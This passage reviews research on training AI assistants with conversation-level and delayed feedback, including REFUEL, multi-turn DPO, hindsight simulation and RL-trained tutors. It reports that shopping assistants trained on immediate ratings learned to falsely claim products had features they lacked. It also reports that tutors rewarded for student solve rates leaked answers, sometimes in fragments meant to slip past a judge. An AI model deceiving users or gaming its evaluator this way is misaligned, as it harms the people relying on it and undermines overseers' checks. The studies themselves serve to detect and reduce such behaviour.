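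To test REFUEL, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on complex reasoning tasks, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's dialogues with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. The researchers also trained versions that used only one of REFUEL's two main ideas, which makes it possible to separate them. These are win rates averaged over five turns, all with the same kind of regression:

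| Source of the conversation history | Trained on last reply only | Trained on replies at any turn, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current assistant's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Looking ahead adds about 2.5 points in either row, and using the assistant's own conversations adds about the same in either column. These gains are modest, since the standard error of a win rate at a single turn is about 2 points. But they suggest that looking ahead accounts for only about half of REFUEL's advantage over ordinary last-turn training.

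REFUEL's best-known result is that its 8B model beat Llama 3.1 70B in long dialogues. The 8B model's win rate against the original model was 57.2% at the fourth turn and 58.6% at the fifth, compared with 53.0% and 55.4% for the 70B model. At the first turn, the 70B model was far ahead, 70.4% to 55.2%, and it had the higher average win rate.

A second experiment used users' questions from existing conversations in a fixed order, so the assistant's responses couldn't change what the user said next. REFUEL still did best, with a win rate of 82.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, against 80.2% for the best alternative. Reasoning support depends most on the part of look-ahead that draws better responses out of the user, and REFUEL's advantage here can't have come from that part.

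The theory behind REFUEL also suggests that reasoning support is hard to teach to an assistant that rarely offers it. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy whose behavior the training data cover. Their error bound grows with the square root of a coverage ratio, which compares how often the better policy gives a reply with how often the assistant in training does. If the ideal tutor always asks a guiding question at some point, and the current assistant does so once in a thousand replies, the ratio is 1,000 and that part of the bound is about 32 times larger than with perfect coverage. Such an assistant will produce few of the comparisons that could teach it to ask guiding questions.

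### Direct preference optimization over many turns

DPO can also learn from pairs of whole conversations, without a reward model or new conversations in each round. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, derive such a loss for AI agents, systems that work through a task in steps and call tools such as search engines. Written for a conversation, the loss for one pair is

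−ln σ( β Σₜ ln[π(yₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)/π₀(yₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)] − β Σₜ ln[π(yₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)/π₀(yₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)] ).

The plus sign marks the preferred conversation and the minus sign the rejected one. Each sum runs over the assistant's replies only. The probability of a whole conversation also includes the probability of each user message, but those probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the starting model, so they cancel in the ratio.

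Every reply in the preferred conversation enters the loss in the same way. When training begins, both sums are 0, and with β at 0.5, the loss pushes up the log-probability of each preferred reply with a weight of 0.25 and pushes down that of each rejected reply with the same weight. The weights change during training but remain equal across the turns of a pair.

Suppose the preferred lesson on the dice problem contains the counting exercise, then a confusing remark about independence, then a good follow-up question. Training makes all three more likely. If the rejected lesson contained an excellent hint that the student ignored, training makes that hint less likely. Truong and colleagues identify such errors as the main weakness of the loss. Over many comparisons the errors tend to cancel, because confusing remarks should appear more often in rejected lessons. When two conversations share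 their first few turns, the terms for those turns cancel exactly, so the loss acts only on the replies after the conversations diverge.

Unpredictable users cause a further problem, which more data won't solve. The derivation treats a whole conversation as a single output that the assistant can choose. Its ideal policy would apply the earlier weighting to whole conversations, as e^(R/β), where R is the conversation's score. Suppose that, given the counting exercise, the student counts 11 rolls half the time and 12 the other half, and that the conversation scores one point more if the student counts 11. With β at 0.5, the student would have to count 11 in 88% of conversations to match the ideal policy, but the assistant can't make that happen once it has set the exercise.

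For the best policy that an assistant can actually follow, the correct relation is

β Σₜ ln[π(yₜ|sₜ)/π₀(yₜ|sₜ)] = R − V(s₁) − L.

V(s₁) is the value of the starting point under that policy, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model. L measures the luck in the user's messages by adding up how much each one raised or lowered the conversation's value relative to what was expected just before it. Two conversations with the same start have the same V(s₁), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. L usually differs between them, but the DPO loss leaves it out. Training with this loss therefore credits the assistant's teaching for the student's lucky count and reinforces whatever the assistant happened to say around it.

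### Agents with tools and assistants with users

If the environment always responds in the same way, L is 0 and the derivation holds. This assumption is reasonable for a calculator but not for a student. Many multi-turn versions of DPO come from work on agents, where the assumption causes less trouble. One of the earliest is Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024 for agents that do tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. It changes the penalty and corrects for differences in length so that the constants in the formula cancel over several steps.

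Agents' tasks also tend to have a clear standard of success. Truong and colleagues give a trajectory a reward of 1 if an AI judge finds that the final answer matches the known solution, and 0 otherwise. Their method tries to assign credit more precisely by matching steps in a successful trajectory with similar steps in a failed one, based on the action taken, the tool used and the agent's memory contents. It then applies a DPO comparison to each matched pair. They report that the full method, which also corrects for unbalanced training data, outperformed GPT-4o and an earlier reinforcement-learning method on four benchmarks.

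These matched comparisons are finer than one comparison per trajectory, but the final answer still determines which step is preferred. The method always prefers the step from the successful trajectory, whether or not that step contributed to the success. If a successful agent made one careless search, the method would still prefer it to a sensible search by the agent that failed.

The scoring could also discourage reasoning support if a developer applied it unchanged to tutoring. Truong and colleagues subtract up to 0.05 for the number of tool calls and up to 0.05 for the number of steps. These deductions can't outweigh a correct answer, but they determine which of two correct trajectories scores higher. Like CollabLLM's token penalty, they would favor a full solution over a guided lesson that reached the same answer. Penalizing extra steps makes sense for an agent, whose intermediate steps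 matter only because they lead to the answer, but in a lesson the student's intermediate steps may be the main benefit.

### Human judgments of turns and of whole conversations

The experiments described so far used AI judges or automatic scores. For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of both individual turns and complete conversations. Their dataset contains 32,459 preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. AI agents wrote the conversations, starting from 15,604 questions on subjects ranging from image editing to visual tutorials. Annotators scored each turn on qualities such as clarity and consistency with what came before. They then scored the whole conversation on other qualities, including whether it met the user's request and took the crucial steps in a sensible order.

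The researchers used these labels to train judge models to predict human raters' preferences. They trained some judges on pairs of replies to the same conversation history, and others on pairs of complete conversations that began with the same question. The judges trained on replies captured human preferences better. Those trained on whole conversations often missed finer distinctions, especially in long exchanges.

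This need not contradict the results from Education Dialogue, because the two studies measured different things. Lang and colleagues trained assistants and compared the resulting conversations, while Chen and colleagues trained only judges and checked how well they predicted labels. Turn-level labels are probably easier to predict, because each one applies to a known piece of text. But if those labels don't account for delayed payoff, a judge can predict them very accurately without accounting for it either.

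Judges trained on turn-level preferences could partly predict conversation-level preferences, and prediction in the other direction was easier. Chen and colleagues think preferences about whole conversations are more stable, while those about single turns depend more on context. The annotation process may also have contributed to this difference, because annotators rated the turns first and used those ratings when judging the whole conversation. Annotators who read each conversation through before scoring any of it might have credited early turns differently.

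Agreement among people ranged from 81% to 84% across the conversation-level qualities, only slightly below the 83% to 86% for the turn-level ones. The AI judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, they matched the human choice only 50% to 55% of the time at both levels, where guessing would give 50%. Some consistently favored the option in a particular position. Newer models may do better, and a text-only lesson doesn't have the added difficulty of judging images. Still, Education Dialogue relies on an AI judge's verdicts about whole conversations, and these results are a reason to check such a judge against people first.

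### What one verdict per conversation costs

Whole-conversation comparisons can credit a hint with its later effects, but each one says very little about any particular hint. Suppose that including a hint raises a conversation's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ. With n comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. For the expected effect to equal two standard errors, we need δ = 1/√n, or

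n = 1/δ².

A hint that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points takes about 100 comparisons to detect. One that raises it by 2 points, which seems plausible for one message among many, takes about 2,500. Even with that many, the observed effect would fall below two standard errors about half the time, so a developer would need roughly twice as many comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

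These figures are for one kind of hint in one kind of situation. A hint that helps a student who has miscounted may annoy one who has already found the answer, so a developer needs enough comparisons for each case to learn when to give it.

Giving both conversations the same beginning, as REFUEL does, removes some of the random variation and so reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose ten turns contribute equally and independently to the noise in the outcome. If the conversations share the first six, only four still vary. For small effects, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of varying turns, so 2,500 falls to about 1,000. This requires restarting the conversation from the middle, which is easy with a simulated user but close to impossible with a real one.

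Another remedy is to train a model, called a critic, to predict the final result from an unfinished conversation. In their experiments, Lang and colleagues use a critic that makes one prediction per turn. Suppose it puts a lesson's chance of winning at 0.50 before the counting exercise and at 0.62 after the student has listed the rolls. The exercise then gets credit for the rise of 0.12, even if the assistant handles the ending badly and the lesson loses. A critic learns from all the training conversations together, so it can identify a promising position without needing many copies of the same hint. But its errors enter the training signal. If the critic hasn't learned that a wrong count can be a useful step, it will penalize the exercise that produced the count. A critic also takes extra memory and makes training less stable, which is why Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to work without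 one.

Some methods for dialogue with users give each turn its own signal, so developers don't need thousands of comparisons of whole conversations to isolate the effect of one hint. The 2025 tutoring method predicts whether the student's next answer will be correct, and the 2026 method rewards a clarifying question for the information it draws out. These methods assume that the turn-level signal tracks the final benefit. That assumption fails when a tutor earns credit by asking easier questions.

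Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, rely less on that assumption. They use plentiful short-term feedback to train a small family of policies, and use the scarce long-term results only to choose among them. In one version, short-term feedback has several parts, and each policy weights them differently. A tutoring assistant might receive separate ratings for correctness, clarity and how much work it leaves to the student. Long-term results would show which weighting serves students best.

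In a numerical example with 50 adjustable quantities, Rastogi and colleagues assume that short-term feedback determines 49 of them well, leaving one for the long-term data to adjust. This reduces the long-term samples needed by about 98%. They built the example to show the method at its best, but the reasoning also applies to hints. If a lesson contains five hints that each raise its chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and the effects add up, then a policy that gives all five has a 10-point advantage over one that gives none. Detecting that advantage takes about 100 comparisons, while detecting the effect of a single hint takes 2,500.

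The developer would learn that this style of tutoring works, but not which of the five hints mattered. The developer can also choose only among the policies that short-term training has produced. If none of them asks the student to count the rolls, the developer can't select one that does, however much long-term data is available.

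## Scoring replies by what happens after the conversation

A conversation can look like a good lesson and still leave the student unable to solve the next problem. Suppose the dice student lists the rolls, removes the duplicate, arrives at 1/11 and thanks the assistant. Most raters who read the whole transcript would approve, but the transcript may not show whether the student understood why the condition "at least one six" changes the answer or only followed each prompt. Checking that requires seeing what the student does later.

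With hindsight feedback, raters see the real or simulated consequences of a conversation before choosing between replies. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a simulated version in *RLHS* for assistants that advise people on purchases and similar decisions.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues divide events into two phases. The user talks to the assistant, and then acts on the advice, for example by buying a television. The benefit, or utility U, is a discounted sum like the one that defines the value of a reply, but it starts only when the conversation ends.

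A rater who judges at the end of the conversation has to estimate U. The foresight value is the average of U according to what the user or a separate rater believes at that moment. The hindsight value is the average of U according to a separate world model that simulates what follows from the user's actions.

An assistant can inflate the foresight value by influencing what the user believes. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score an unsuitable purchase as −1, buying nothing as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. If the assistant falsely claims that Option A has 8K, the customer buys it and expects a utility of 1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and expects 0. The false claim therefore scores one point higher than the truth in foresight, but one point lower in hindsight.

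For hindsight to work, the assistant's claims must affect the simulated outcome only through the customer's choice. They can change which television the customer buys, but not which features it has. If a developer put the whole conversation into the world model's prompt, the model might simulate a customer delighted with Option A's 8K, and the assistant would again be rewarded for the false claim. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

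The world model can then make mistakes without giving the assistant a reason to mislead. Suppose it wrongly gives Option A a 30% chance of having 8K. Persuading the customer to buy it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for honesty. If the world model put the chance above 50%, the bad advice would score higher than honesty, but the assistant couldn't cause that error by describing the television more persuasively.

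### Pleasing the customer

The main experiment was a simulated marketplace. Each product had a price and eight features, which only the assistant could see. The customer could buy one of three products or none. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,800 for a television when a $1,000 one was also suitable scored 0.56.

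Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of conversations. For immediate feedback, it chose when the conversation ended. For hindsight feedback, it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preferences for each task and trained smaller Llama models on them, using both DPO and PPO, a common algorithm for training against a reward model. These are the results for Llama 2 7B in the marketplace:

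| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers' satisfaction rose but their utility fell, and by the end they would have done better to ignore the assistant and buy nothing.

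Hindsight feedback reversed the fall in utility, but satisfaction was lower than with immediate feedback. On the original five-point scale, the PPO models' satisfaction ratings correspond to about 4.9 with immediate feedback and 3.8 with hindsight. A developer who tracked only satisfaction would therefore have chosen the assistant trained on immediate feedback, which misled its customers.

The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own, much smaller model as the world model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12. They report the same pattern for assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

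All of those customers were simulated. To see how real people would react, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and assigned half to each version of a Llama 3 8B shopping assistant. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
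| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that people can miss a large difference even when they judge a complete conversation. The early ratings did not correlate significantly with utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other assistant. Training an assistant to earn high ratings may therefore make the ratings less informative.

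The study only approximated real shopping, since participants shopped for an assigned requirement, chose from fixed questions and read answers the models had generated beforehand. The training labels came from an AI judge, so the study tested the resulting assistants on people but didn't test human hindsight as a source of training data.

### From purchases to skills

A correct full solution can still mislead a student. A student who finds every step clear may expect to solve the next problem alone, much as the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned with the answer-giving chatbot. A rater who saw a later exam result would not have to rely on the student's impression.

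People notice a bad purchase quickly, but they may never notice that they failed to learn a skill. The dice student might never see another conditional probability problem. A student who does see one and gets it wrong may blame the exam, and can't know how a different reply would have turned out. Similarly, people in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they couldn't find out whether they had passed up a suitable product.

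Timing also matters for the theory. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the range of possible rewards at a single step. With γ at 0.9, this limit is about 0.05 after 50 steps, but 3.1 after ten. A short simulation could therefore miss most of the benefit of a hint if that benefit arrives in next month's exam.

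Conversation and outcome are also harder to keep separate in teaching, because a student's ability should depend on the lesson, whereas a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant says about it. A developer can hide the conversation from whoever sets and marks the test, but the simulated student has to read it. The tutor can therefore raise its score in a new way, by writing whatever makes the simulated student answer correctly, and the easiest thing to write is the answer itself.

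### Testing the student after the lesson

In tutoring, a developer can test the student instead of waiting for a skill to prove useful. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used the results of such tests to train Qwen2.5 7B as a tutor, with another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the student. The two models worked through 10,000 mathematics problems that were fairly hard for Llama, in conversations of up to 16 turns. Either the student began with an attempt or the tutor began by asking for one.

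After each conversation, the student answered the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the solve rate. An AI judge also read the conversation four times, twice to look for leaked answers and twice to assess helpfulness. The reward was

r = solve rate − λ × (1 if any of the four verdicts is a rejection, otherwise 0).

The penalty λ determines whether giving away the answer scores higher than guiding the student. Suppose a student solves the problem 95% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after a guided conversation that the judge accepts. At λ = 0.25, the leaked answer scores 0.70 and the guidance 0.60. At λ = 0.75, the leak scores only 0.20. A leak that the judge catches scores higher than an accepted conversation only if it raises the solve rate by more than λ, which is impossible once λ is above 1.

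The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely. If the judge rejects all eight, they all receive the same penalty, so their rewards differ only by solve rate. Even with a high λ, the tutor could then learn to leak answers until it happened to produce a conversation the judge accepted.

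Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different AI model checking for leaks:

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
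| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of these leaks and reduced the gain in solve rate by only about five points. Higher penalties generally meant fewer leaks and less success. The exception at λ = 1 may just reflect variation between training runs.

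The tutors trained with GRPO also did better than one trained with DPO on pairs of conversations in which the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. The DPO tutor learned from a fixed set of conversations, while GRPO kept generating new ones with the current tutor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing the student.

The solve rate is a weak measure of learning because the student answers the same problem with the conversation still in view, and so could pass by copying. The judge therefore has to distinguish teaching from giving the answer, and a tutor may get around the judge by giving the answer away in pieces. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties used fragments such as "2+3=?" as well as stating solutions outright.

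A tutor that gains little on this test may still teach people well, which is another reason for caution. LearnLM, Google's teaching model, hardly improved the simulated student's solve rate, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may be too strict about not giving away answers. But real students did well with LearnLM in the UK trial, although human tutors supervised it and it may have been a different version.

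A better test would give the student a new problem based on the same idea, without the transcript, as the Turkish exam did. This is difficult when the student is an ordinary language model, because it keeps nothing from a conversation that is no longer in its prompt. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned. They leave this to future work and haven't tried the tutor with real students.

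### When quick success pays more

Rewarding a tutor for test results can also push it towards direct answers if the reward depends on how soon the student succeeds. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) give the tutor 1 point if a simulated student solves a problem correctly within 20 turns and −1 if the turns run out.

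Their method makes the learning problem much smaller. The trained policy takes in 25 numbers that describe the student, including whether the student seems frustrated, has written an equation or has just made a mistake. It then picks one of four actions rather than choosing every word: instruct, encourage, ask a question or bring a distracted student back to the problem. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, turns the action into a message. Training such a policy needs no specialized graphics chips, and a developer can see what each message was for.

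Nam and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.9 per turn, so a correct solution scores 0.9⁴ = 0.66 on turn 4 but 0.28 on turn 12. One approach might always succeed on turn 12, while another either succeeds on turn 4 or fails. A failure on turn 20 scores −0.12 after discounting, so the quick approach has the higher expected score if it works more than about 52% of the time. A developer who wanted every student to eventually reach a solution would choose the slow approach.

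Discounting is reasonable when time is short or a student is likely to leave. In a lesson, however, the extra eight turns may include the student's own attempts, and this reward counts them only as delay. The reward also includes nothing from after the conversation that could offset the penalty.

The policy was trained on simulated conversations about one average-speed problem, and on that problem it raised the success rate well above that of a tutor that relied on a prompt alone. But the comparison may have favored the trained tutor. The baseline's prompt included a rule against giving the solution explicitly. The published prompt for the trained tutor omits this rule, although it includes examples from conversations written under it.

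On seven new problems, the advantage practically disappeared, and both tutors succeeded about 27% of the time. A policy that imitated the actions in a set of exploratory conversations reached 36%. On the two problems where it did especially well, it instructed the student far more often than the reward-trained policy did. Nam and colleagues warn that so much instruction may be poor teaching. The reward can't show whether it is, because a correct answer counts the same whether the student worked it out or repeated an explanation.

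### Scoring the teaching instead

One response to weak tests is to put more weight on how the tutor teaches. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an AI judge score each complete conversation on eight qualities: accuracy, avoiding leaked answers, completeness, managing the student's mental load, guidance through questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An incomplete lesson gets no points for any of them.

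The simulated student is more detailed than in the earlier work. It has a record of what it has mastered and a profile that includes perseverance and attention. The record changes during the conversation, and the judge uses it to decide whether the tutor's replies suited the student. But none of the eight scores measures a gain in mastery, so the reward still measures the lesson rather than what the student learned from it.

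When Chang and colleagues scored these qualities alone, lessons averaged 15 rounds. Adding a penalty for length reduced the average to 6.9. The penalty also lowered the guidance score from 93.3 to 88.6 and the adaptation score from 93.9 to 90.7, but accuracy rose from 88.4 to 94.0.

Their penalty is gentler than CollabLLM's token penalty. They sort each quality score into one of five bands, and extra turns can lower a score only as far as the bottom of its band. For example, a long lesson in the 0.6 to 0.8 band for guidance starts at 0.7 and can't fall below 0.6, while a shorter lesson in the band below gets at most 0.5. The tutor therefore shortens lessons only where the judge rates their quality as roughly equal.

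Experienced teachers then compared complete simulated conversations without knowing which tutor was which. The table shows how often they preferred PEARL to each competitor, counting a tie as half a win, and the average score another AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave each competitor. PEARL's average score from Gemini was 84.2.

| Competitor | Teachers' preference for PEARL | Competitor's score from the AI judge |
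|---|---|---|
| InnoSpark-plus 72B | 83.3% | 47.1 |
| MuduoLLM 14B | 79.5% | 52.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, PEARL's base model | 66.5% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.9% | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2% | 90.4 |

The teachers preferred PEARL to its base model and to two systems built for tutoring. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL, even though these general-purpose models had only been told to teach through questions. Specialized training helped the smaller model, but not enough to overtake stronger models with a suitable prompt.

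The teachers and the AI judge ranked the tutors in the same order, so the judge's rankings seem to reflect much of what teachers like in a lesson. Chang and colleagues also found that their own reward model matched teachers' choices on 82% of 300 pairs. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train on expert opinion, but they give no direct evidence about learning, because the teachers read transcripts of a simulated student and nobody took a test afterwards. The teachers could have made the same mistake as a rater who approves of the dice student's tidy lesson.

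### Asking people again later

Simulated students and AI judges let researchers score replies without waiting for real people, but this leaves out what happens to those people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking real users to judge a conversation again after they have had a chance to act on it.

The browser extension BITE asks people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about nine kinds of task, such as travel, shopping or homework. It then checks Gmail for a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. If the email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the user the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

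In a two-week trial, BITE captured 182 conversations from eight people, and 71 of these received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed most clearly. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down, and the average change across paired ratings was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). The other changes weren't statistically significant. If nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 would be 23%, so this is weak evidence of a general fall in trust. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

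The participants' reasons for changing their ratings are more informative. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading papers related to a school project and having more time to think. Neither would have known enough at the end of the conversation to give the later rating.

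Homework and assignments made up 69% of the captured conversations, so the approach covers uses where reasoning support matters. But an email is a poor signal of learning, because a student who solves the next problem alone doesn't receive a confirmation. The extension also asks for an opinion, and students can misjudge their own learning whether they are asked two minutes or two days later. A short problem on the same idea would give a developer more information than another rating.

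### Obstacles to using later results

BITE doesn't train a model, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim to know which of two ratings is right. A developer who wanted to train a model on later results from real people would face several further problems.

Follow-up results can mislead when some people drop out. In the worked example, 60% of students succeed later after a guiding question and 40% after a full solution. Suppose half of the students who got the solution answer a follow-up, whether or not they succeeded. Among those who got the question, half of those who failed answer, but only a fifth of those who succeeded do, because the rest no longer need the assistant. The observed success rates are then 37.5% for the question and 40% for the solution, so the better reply looks worse. Collecting more follow-ups in the same way wouldn't help. A compulsory exam avoids much of this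 problem, which is one advantage of working with schools.

Between the conversation and the exam, a student may also ask a teacher, watch a video or use another assistant, any of which can affect the result. Gebreegziabher and colleagues similarly note that their emails don't show that the user acted on the advice or that the conversation caused anything. If a developer randomly assigns the replies, these influences should balance out on average, but they still add noise. A trial testing just one change to the replies needs about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%. If only 39% of the students provided a later result, the same as the share of BITE's conversations with both ratings, the trial would have to start with about 4,000 in each group.

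Privacy limits how closely a developer can follow people. BITE stores visited sites, page titles and times in the user's own browser. At each follow-up, it asks permission to share only the relevant activity between the conversation and the email. Most participants had few concerns, but one called the research "a bit personal". Tutoring could require more sensitive links, such as matching a child's conversations with school results. Asking permission each time gives people control, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree, which can bias the data as drop-out does.

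Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult. A trial that knowingly gave some students worse help before an important exam would be hard to defend, but comparing two reasonable tutoring styles would be easier to justify if there were no good reason to think either was worse.

Even a perfect result may be out of date when it arrives, as a rater's forecast can be, because the value of a guiding question depends on how well the assistant follows it up. If the exam comes three months after the lesson and the developer updates the assistant every month, the results apply to an assistant three versions old. They might show that guiding questions fail even though the current assistant has learned to follow them up. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new conversations as the tutor changes,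 which works because their simulated student takes the test immediately.

A developer could use late results for decisions that change slowly, such as how much work a tutor should usually leave to the student. This resembles the approach of Rastogi and colleagues, who use scarce long-term data to choose among policies trained on quick feedback. Late results could also show which quick measures are worth using. For example, if students whose lessons scored well for guidance did better in later exams, but students whose lessons had high solve rates did not, the developer would have a reason to reward guidance. That finding could hold for several versions of the assistant, but the developer would need to check it again after training, because an assistant that optimizes for the guidance score may find ways to raise it that don't help students.

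## What simulated users can stand in for

A simulated student can take a test as soon as the lesson ends, and again whenever the developer changes the tutor. This speed is the main reason most methods that go beyond a single reply use simulation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor, for example, needed about 80,000 lessons for one pass through its training problems. Running those lessons with real students would be slow and expensive, and the students couldn't start the same lesson afresh several times.

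### Messages, solutions and skills

A developer might want a simulator to reproduce what a user says next, whether the user solves the problem, or whether the user learns something that lasts. In the dice example, these are the student's count of 12 rolls, whether the student reaches the answer 1/11, and how the student does on a similar problem next week. A simulator can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a model could write convincing student messages but solve far more problems than students do.

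Lasting learning is the hardest to simulate, partly because the language model may know the answer before the lesson starts. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to act as if it knew only part of the subject. Its messages aren't tied to a fixed record of what the student knows, so its errors may look like an expert's slips instead of a stable misconception. If the simulated dice student finds the duplicate roll after a hint, it may not have learned anything from the hint.

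Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that a model playing a user may reveal knowledge the user is supposed to lack. In their test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise offered an answer to its own question.

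Simulated users also don't tire as people do. When Naous and colleagues tested whether models could identify where real users had ended their conversations, GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100. An ordinary language model also doesn't retain any skill from a conversation that could be tested a week later.

Simulated students who never give up can make a tutor look more effective than it would be with real students. Suppose one tutor takes the dice student through twelve small questions, while another asks three and then explains the rest. The simulated student reaches 1/11 in 95% of lessons with the first tutor and 80% with the second. If real students are equally able but have a 10% chance of leaving after each question, only 28% get through all twelve, so the first tutor's success rate falls to 27% and the second's to 58%. A developer who trained on the simulated results would pick the wrong tutor.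 These numbers are invented, but pacing was the most common reason human tutors edited the model's messages in the LearnLM trial.

### Models trained to imitate users

Naous and colleagues think models like GPT-4o make poor simulated users because their training as assistants leads them to write complete, tidy messages. Real users leave things out, rephrase and lose interest. The researchers therefore trained a model, UserLM, on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to write the user's messages and decide when to stop.

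UserLM resembled people more closely than assistant models simulating users did on most measures. It scored 63.5 on recognizing the end of a conversation. An AI-text detector gave its opening messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. Using a larger assistant model as the simulator didn't reliably help, but a larger UserLM did better than a smaller one on every measure.

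The assistant's score also depended on which model simulated the user. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no scores from real users on these tasks. Some of the drop may come from harder tasks instead of more lifelike users, because UserLM revealed less of the necessary information and often added its own requirements, such as forbidding a built-in function.

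### Simulated and real customers

Two 2026 studies compared simulated users with people. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes orders or flight bookings and a program checks the final database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were too cooperative. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as people were.

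UserLM did poorly here, packing nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did and sometimes introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and the other three simulators built to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. A lower score for the assistant therefore doesn't by itself show that the simulated user is realistic.

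A simulator that raised every reply's success rate by the same ten points would do little harm in training, because the better reply would still score higher. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors that varied between tasks. They gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

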